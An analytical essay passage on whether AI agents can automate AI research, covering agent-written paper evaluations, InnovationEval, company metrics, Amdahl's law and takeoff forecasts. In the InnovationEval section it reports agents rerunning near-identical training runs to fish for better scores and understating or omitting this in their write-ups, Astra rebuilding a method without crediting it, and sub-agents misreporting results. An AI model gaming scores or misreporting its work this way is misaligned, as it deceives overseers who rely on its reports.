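The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped an idea as soon as one test failed. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. After a few signals from inside the model failed, the TabPFN agent concluded that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called "a huge leap".

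Weak tests can quickly eliminate good ideas. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three sound ideas once each will reject all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so early rejections pushed them towards the least interesting ones.

Kirgis and colleagues count this poor judgement of what good research requires as one of five failures. Another was that the agents responded to criticism uncreatively. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews included many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also trusted the most lenient outside tool too much.

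The third failure was that the agents rarely started over. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained. It could have given the problem to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it seldom did. The agents also managed their resources badly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, they lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool, although the team had already paid for it.

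The agents were honest about their results, however. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival method on an equal training budget, which overturned the paper's main claim. Secondary agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

### How much two rejections can show

Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. If agents could write an acceptable paper for 70% of such questions, they would still fail on both about 9% of the time. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The scores are stronger evidence than the decisions because neither paper came close to acceptance.

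The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. Two of the evaluation's leaders, Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their doubts could have influenced their research. The team tried to limit these biases by recruiting collaborators with other views and publishing the reviews.

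The design may also have encouraged weak papers, because each agent had to submit one even if it had found nothing worth publishing. The original researchers had months and far more GPU time than the agents, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left much of their budgets unused.

To find out whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent used a real dataset in which the data had changed, while the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it again contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had already spent most of the money when it began to scale up a promising solution.

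### Matching a published invention

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, gives agents a score but leaves them to invent the method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to develop a new way of training a language model after pre-training, giving each agent 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for either model to have seen it.

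The agents could measure how well each trained model performed. But they couldn't use the score to decide which kind of method to invent, or to tell whether a first version failed because of a bad idea or a bad implementation. They also couldn't use it to tell whether a gain came from their new mechanism or from another change they had made.

Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

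Both agents nevertheless overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Epoch AI excluded these gains. A reward for the best reported score would teach agents to behave this way.

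Sol had behaved differently on the TabPFN question, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Only InnovationEval had a number that Sol could raise by repeating runs, which would explain the difference, but one run of each kind is too little to establish the cause.

Agents also struggled when they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

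The percentages come from a comparison with one successful paper, which leaves out other researchers who may have used as much computing on ideas that failed. Some human experts given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might also have achieved less than 15% of SDPO's gain. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score.

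Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly, because the next generation of models may train on a paper once it is public, as Astra and Fable 5.1 probably did. Each new model therefore needs new questions, which makes it hard to measure progress by repeating the same test.

### What AI companies measure in their own work

AI companies can observe thousands of research tasks that outsiders never see. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

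An agent can go from wasting a researcher's time to saving it when its success rate rises from 23% to 46%. Suppose a task takes her three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, she does the task herself. With a 23% success rate, she spends an average of 1 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.3 hours per task, which is longer than doing it without the agent. With a 46% success rate, she spends 2.6 hours. She saves more time if she can reuse part of a failed attempt, and less if mistakes are hard to spot. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

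Agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives a rate of 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. Agents therefore can't yet reliably build the training tasks they would need to become better researchers.

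These differences don't match how easily the work can be checked. Agents did worst at building research infrastructure, such as code for running models, even though developers can test much of that code automatically. TechRadar reports a 43% success rate for this work, compared with 58% for analysis and 69% for communicating results. The coding tasks may be harder, or people may accept a summary more readily than a program that has to work.

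The rise over time is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose agents always succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grows from 20% to 50%, overall success rises from 24% to 45%, although the agents haven't improved. Conversely, researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide real progress. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

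OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. The pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but said they had developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

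This is some of the most direct evidence about idea generation in a leading company, but it relies on people's memories. In a long conversation, it may be unclear who had an idea first, and people may overrate their own part. The reports also cover only ideas that made it into a model, so they don't show how many bad suggestions researchers rejected. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely. Even so, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, so an agent can evidently be a valuable assistant without being able to run a project.

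The 26% figure mentioned earlier for Anthropic's own research comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, published in September. The index measures how much of the work AI does, so it can rise because staff delegate more, even if the agents' success rate stays the same. In June, Anthropic said people had become the bottleneck in reviewing Claude's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company can therefore automate a large share of its coding and still depend on people to decide whether the results are good.

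Both companies are reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying tasks. METR cautions that accounts of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes, and that those contributions are hard to compare with the human effort involved.

### Why the agents fail

In the shadow evaluations, the agents were good at coding and repairing servers, which developers can check automatically, and bad at choosing data and deciding when to abandon an approach. This is roughly what one would expect if missing feedback in training were the main problem, but the results would look the same if good judgement were harder to learn than coding, however much feedback developers had.

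Both papers were too long, even though a program can count pages instantly, so a lack of automatic checks can't explain failures like this. The length of the projects is a more likely cause. When an agent's record becomes too long for the model's context, OpenClaw compresses it, and instructions can get lost. A developer could train agents to handle this, but only by having them practise on long projects. At the budget of the shadow evaluations, a single update based on 800 attempts would cost $2.4 million in model use and take 115,200 hours of agent time. Training is hard in this case because feedback is slow, even though the result is easy to check.

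The program around the model probably explains some of the failures too. A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent 5 times, and each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought a limitation of the program might explain a failed run. Agents also wasted their budgets in opposite ways in OpenClaw and Codex, so the waste may depend on the set-up or the model.

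Poor judgement seems to depend less on the program, because it appeared with both programs. *InnovatorBench*, which tested agents on 20 research tasks, found related weaknesses using a third program and older models, such as GPT-5. Its agents were impatient, managed resources badly and relied too much on standard patterns of reasoning. The tasks had automatic scores, which is further evidence that adding a score doesn't remove such weaknesses. But all three programs were fairly general, and an AI company may have a better one designed for research.

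Agents may also have a broader weakness in learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which frontier models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but didn't improve. This weakness would hold back a research agent even if every experiment gave a clear result. Such weaknesses need not be permanent. Opus 4.8's literature reviews and writing were much worse when it attempted the same two research questions without extended reasoning, so more thinking does help with parts of the work.

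An experiment with brief human advice could narrow down the causes. Researchers could restart the TabPFN agent from its state after 14 hours, telling it only to retest its rejected ideas on larger, real datasets. Blinded reviewers could then compare its paper with one from an agent restarted at the same point without advice. If the advice made the paper much better, the agent would have been missing a decision that a supervisor can supply in a minute. If the paper stayed just as weak, the agent would need more help than being told when to revisit rejected ideas.

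## Could progress on measurable tasks alone be enough?

Agents that fail at open-ended research could still speed up AI development, because much of what companies want to improve is easy to measure, such as a model's loss, training time, running cost and benchmark scores. That may be enough for a company that only wants to improve its models faster than it does now. A self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or computing power, is much harder to achieve.

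### Many small gains

Many small improvements can compound into a large one. Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that human researchers at a single company make its use of computing about four times as efficient each year. A company could achieve this through one breakthrough or 140 separate 1% improvements, since 1.01¹⁴⁰ ≈ 4.

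The main nanoGPT speedrun has progressed this way. According to METR, contributors cut the training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, and no single change contributed more than 8%. The contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Agents can do much of this trial and error cheaply. Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes to find its 20 improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. Agents can also run checks that people neglect. One found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

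### Helping researchers instead of replacing them

Daniel Paleka's post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that agents can speed up AI research without finding improvements themselves. He accepts that research depends on taste, which nobody really knows how to train, but argues that a company can still shorten the time between having an idea and learning whether it works. Agents can turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs and odd data, and flag runs that go wrong.

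Measurable tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and developers can create many training examples and rewards for them. Developers can also record their own researchers' computer work and train a model to imitate it. A company could therefore speed up its research a lot even if its agents still failed every test of independent research.

This is a good argument against using such tests to measure acceleration. But the title is overstated, because the work agents can't do limits how much faster the whole process can become.

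### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing in 1967, gives the size of that limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 70% of the work becomes 100 times faster and the other 30% doesn't change, the overall speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.007) ≈ 3.3 times. Making the 70% instantaneous would barely increase that, because the other 30% would still take as long as before.

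| Share of work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

Narayanan and Kapoor invoke the law in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect quick progress on tasks where a program can check the result, such as making models more efficient, but they doubt this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Their shadow evaluations suggest that judgement in open-ended research is one bottleneck, though they aren't sure that AI progress depends on it. Computing power and data from real-world experiments may be others. Some bottlenecks may not be visible yet because they haven't limited progress so far. For example, it wasn't clear how much good training environments for reinforcement learning mattered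 until developers found them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if many such bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the suitable work would bring only a small overall gain. Whether the gain is small depends on how much of the work is suitable. An overall speed-up of 3.3 times would fit ten years of progress into three, which is not small, though it is well short of an explosion. Paleka could therefore be right about acceleration even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt explosive progress.

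The available figures are consistent with Amdahl's law. METR notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with its Mythos model, while staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. A separate METR survey found an increase of about twofold. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

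### Replacing judgement with experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that every project still needs the same amount of human judgement. But when experiments take few resources to run, a researcher can choose them less carefully and run more of them.

Suppose a researcher spends 3 hours choosing each experiment and 7 hours coding and running it, and 30% of her experiments lead to an improvement. Each improvement then takes 10/0.3 ≈ 33 hours. Now suppose agents do the 7 hours of work in about 4 minutes. If she chooses as carefully as before, an improvement takes about 10 hours, which is the 3.3-fold gain from Amdahl's law. If she instead spends 6 minutes on each choice, an experiment takes 10 minutes in total, or about 0.17 hours. Even if only 5% of these experiments succeed, an improvement takes 0.17/0.05 = 3.4 hours, almost ten times as fast as it was without agents.

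The hasty approach needs 20 experiments per improvement instead of about 3. If each experiment uses 40 GPU-hours, an improvement takes 800 GPU-hours instead of 133. Agents can't make a 40-hour training run finish in 4 minutes, so the calculation only works for short experiments. If noise makes a test approve 10% of useless ideas, the hasty approach produces about two false improvements for every real one, while the careful approach produces one for every four real ones.

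Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra research effort helps only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. A thousand agents can test a thousand settings at once, but an experiment that depends on the results can't start until those tests finish.

How many experiments it takes to replace good judgement depends on how ideas are related. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2025), compares innovation to searching a landscape. If the landscape is random, how well one idea works reveals nothing about the next, so testing is the only way to find good ideas and intelligence doesn't help. If the landscape has structure, a researcher who understands that structure can skip most of the tests. Weak judgement therefore requires the most extra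 experiments in fields where earlier results contain many clues about what to try next.

### When the easy gains run out

Even with unlimited experiments, an agent may run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is

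λ · exp(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ) · exp(−rₕxₕ)

λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, xₕ and xₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and rₕ and rₐ are the rates at which each finds the remaining apples. Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money (rₕ = 1, rₐ = 10).

| Total budget | Apples left with people only | Apples left with the agent only | Apples left with the best mix |
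|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% | 11% |

The best plan is to spend the first 0.18 units on the agent and the rest on people. This saves about 0.23 units compared with using people alone, however large the project becomes. The agent therefore provides a one-time gain instead of a lasting speedup, and running it a second time adds almost nothing.

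A better AI model can find harder improvements, which produces another jump. If companies release models often enough, these jumps may look like steady progress. Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that their model leaves out the new work that human discoveries create for agents. A new optimizer, for instance, has settings that an agent can tune. Their model also defines an easy improvement as one that the agent can find, so it can't predict which improvements will be easy.

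METR's speedrun experiment partly supports the model. The two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, kept speeding up training as they spent more, but each further gain cost more than the last. With up to $10,000 per run, they made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings, and the speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The starting recipe already included some improvements by earlier agents, so there were probably fewer easy gains left.

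However, the agents' abilities have grown quickly. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. By August 2026, Fable 5 could get most of the way to the human record without that help, though it still relied on techniques similar to published ones.

In the apple-picking model, agents can sustain the acceleration by themselves only if there are enough apples just above their current reach. If the improvements from one extra unit of reach give the next generation another 0.8 units, the gains shrink each time and add up to 5 units, including the first. If the next generation gets 1.2 units instead, the gains keep growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a similar threshold with a different model. For progress to sustain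 itself, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%, though they think it is rising.

Even a self-sustaining rise in measured performance might not make AI better at most other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a company improving its models against internal benchmarks could mistake higher scores for general ability. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. This objection is weaker for training speed and running costs, because those measures are close to what the company wants.

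### How much past progress came from new ideas

These positions reflect a disagreement about how much AI progress comes from adjusting and combining known methods, and how much comes from new ideas. Cunningham and Shetty call the first kind of improvement shallow and the second deep. In the speedrun, lowering a limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15 was a shallow change, and the Muon optimizer was a deep one. Muon cut the training time by 21%, while two of the changes credited to agents saved about 1% each. Developers later used Muon in models with up to a trillion parameters.

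In an April note, METR (2026) classified all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of about 21. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, that is 89% of the progress. If the same were true of AI research generally, agents could speed up most of it without deep ideas. But some of the moderate changes were adaptations that needed expert knowledge, so agents may not be able to make all of them.

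The speedrun also drew heavily on ideas from elsewhere. Techniques that contributors copied unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, while adapted techniques made it 3.0 times faster and new inventions 1.6 times faster. One record cut the time by 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released software library, a simple change that depended on other people's sophisticated work. As the supply of ready-made ideas shrank, contributors had to invent more. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one, although it used a language model to guess how long people worked.

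The longer history of language models suggests nearly the opposite split. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023, again on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer provided 72%, and switching to Chinchilla scaling provided most of the rest. An earlier study estimated a total gain 6.5 times as large. Even if small improvements explained that entire difference, the two big changes would account for about seven-tenths of the larger total on the logarithmic scale.

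The two results are compatible because the speedrun started with a Transformer, so it already included the most important idea. It also used a small model, while Gundlach and colleagues' figures include gains that grow with compute. Their second change, Chinchilla scaling, is hard to classify. It transformed how companies trained models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found it by training many models and measuring the loss, which an agent with enough compute might also have done.

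Neither study settles how much progress came from better training data. Reed cites analysts who think it explains most of the recent gains in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they report that most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. If data matters most, agents could contribute a lot by testing ways to filter it, but they would still need people or outside companies to supply data that doesn't exist yet.

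The effect of agents also depends on whether small improvements can continue without new ideas. Suppose agents make small improvements arrive ten times as fast while new ideas arrive at the old rate. If the two are independent and small improvements provide 12% of progress, the total rate roughly doubles (0.88 + 10 × 0.12 ≈ 2.1). If they provide 89%, it rises about ninefold. But if each new idea allows only a limited number of small improvements, agents will use them up sooner and then wait for the next idea. In the long run, progress would be no faster than the supply of new ideas, even if small improvements made up 89% of it. The speedrun's growing reliance on invention is some evidence of such a limit, but the speedrun is only one small training task.

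## How do forecasting models treat the gap between automated coding and automated research?

To predict when AI research will be automated, forecasters usually estimate when agents will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, then how much longer agents will need to master the rest of the work, above all research taste. The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo.

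### The gap in AI 2027

In April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its supplements defined milestones along the way. A superhuman coder would be as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every programmer matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. A superhuman AI researcher would meet the same standard for research as a whole.

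AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement for these forecasts, explains how the supplements estimated the time between milestones. The forecasters guessed how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI. They also guessed how much AI would speed up research at each milestone, and a simulation moved gradually from the first speed to the second. If the speed-up grows exponentially with progress, the gap is

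t = H · (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) / ln(v₂/v₁)

where H is the human-only time and v₁ and v₂ are the two speed-ups. Suppose that people alone would need four years and that AI speeds up research 5 times at the start and 25 times at the end. The gap is then just under five months. With speed-ups of 2 and 5, it is 16 months.

The earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive treated labour as the only input to software progress. It left out the computing that experiments need and ignored that improvements get harder to find. With median parameters, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from early automation and one to including experiment compute. The rest came from slower projected growth in compute and staff and other parameter changes.

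*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

### Dating the automated coder

The new model replaces the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which can take over all of an AI company's coding work. The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive using METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR measures task length by how long people take to complete each task in a set that is mostly coding. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the time horizon until it reaches a level that seems sufficient to replace the coding staff.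 It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research, and it allows the time horizon to double faster over time.

Nobody knows which time horizon is sufficient. Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. According to the writer Ramez Naam, METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach one working month after 23 months and 100 working years after 64 months.

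Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the wait is

t = d · log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and d is the doubling time. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and d at five months. With those values, the wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

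The starting value is uncertain because it relies partly on programmers' own impressions, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A METR study measured a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would push the forecast arrival of the automated coder back by about a year.

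### Turning code into research progress

Once agents can write all the code, the speed of research depends on how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses them. The AI Futures Model combines coding labour and compute into experiment throughput with a constant-elasticity formula. Its standard form is

X = [α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where X is the throughput, C is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of coding labour, from people and AI together. All three are relative to today's level. The weight α reflects the importance of compute, and ρ determines how easily labour can replace it. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the result.

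If α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, values chosen for illustration, a hundredfold increase in coding labour multiplies throughput by only 1.98, and no amount of coding labour could more than double it. With ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law.

Research taste enters as a multiplier:

research effort = X · T

T represents research taste, measured as the average value of an experiment given how well researchers choose and interpret it. Doubling T has the same effect as doubling both coding labour and compute. So when compute is scarce and coding is already automated, better taste is the main way AI can speed up research further. In the model, taste rises with effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The gap ends when an AI's taste matches that of the company's best human researcher. The AI Futures Project still calls such an AI a superhuman AI researcher,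 though its definition no longer requires the extra speed and copies.

### The taste-only singularity

After that point, AI research might accelerate without more compute. In a taste-only singularity, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed arrives sooner than the one before because research taste improves, even though coding labour and compute stay fixed.

Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Let E be effective compute and suppose that taste grows as E^m. Suppose also that further progress gets harder, so that the growth rate of E is proportional to T · E^(−β). Taste doubles when E has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m). By then, the growth rate has changed by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), so each doubling takes

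b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find (m > β), b is less than 1 and progress accelerates.

The published median values correspond to β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which gives

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, and there is no taste-only singularity. *AI 2027* used values equivalent to a b of about 0.64 to 0.78. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 7.4 years with b = 1.2 and 2.8 years with b = 0.7.

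The uncertainty is large, with b below 1 in 38% of the model's simulations. Growing compute can also speed up research when taste alone cannot. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might also automate chip design and production.

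### Where weak feedback enters

The model accounts for slow experiments mostly through their use of C. A long training run uses more of it, so a company can run fewer of them. But long runs also make researchers wait, and Kokotajlo acknowledged in December 2025 that he still had to think about such delays. The August update added one by having software improvements take effect only after the company has trained a new model. This lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

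The model has no variable for how well anyone can verify research results, so verification matters only through the rate at which taste improves. The AI Futures Project estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on various metrics. Such data include only skills that have some kind of score, so the estimate may be too high for judgement that is hard to score. If weak feedback made taste improve a quarter more slowly, m would fall to 0.186 and b would rise from 1.2 to 1.6.

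The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast timeline a little, particularly if synthetic data proved unreliable. He adjusted his own forecast for this by hand, which is the closest the December forecast came to accounting for a shortage of good training signals.

In response to the worry that taste will lag behind, Kokotajlo says he expects agents' taste to have improved a lot by the time autonomous agents make coding ten or a hundred times as fast. He also thinks that larger versions of current systems, trained on more varied and much longer tasks, could plausibly automate nearly all AI research. Both points are judgments rather than measurements, and the second depends on developers being able to score those longer tasks.

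How easily tasks can be verified also affects the time horizon used to predict when the automated coder will arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress and a factor of 3 about six. These delays stay fixed only if all the horizons grow at the same rate.

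### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

Kokotajlo also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His medians for the two milestones were therefore about a year apart, though the difference between those medians is not quite the same as his median for the gap.

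On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Since a superhuman AI researcher must also be able to do all the coding, Lifland's expected date for automated coding is now at least two years earlier than it was three months before.

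The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

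In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched that effect, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. When they also required the effect to have been 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth than the first condition alone usually did. Simpler extrapolations gave July or September 2027 for research taste and mid-2028 for the productivity gains that staff report.

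Keeping only the few simulations that fit a surprising result is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were wrong, but it can mislead if the surprise had another cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments.

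Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the improvement. METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, but that further automation could make the figure too low. The result is good evidence that Anthropic improves its models faster on measurable tasks, but much weaker evidence on whether agents are getting better at choosing research questions.

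Outsiders can't check the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the published version "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

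Tadepalli also objects to the step after automated research. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and tasks without clear answers may hold it back there. The METR result can't settle this because it covers only AI development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts more of the update. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others now treat superintelligence in that year as the default.

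### Putting measured taste into the model

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how quickly research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess with the trend from TasteVal, their test of how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on that test has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's index. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, research taste doubles about every 8 points.

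| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

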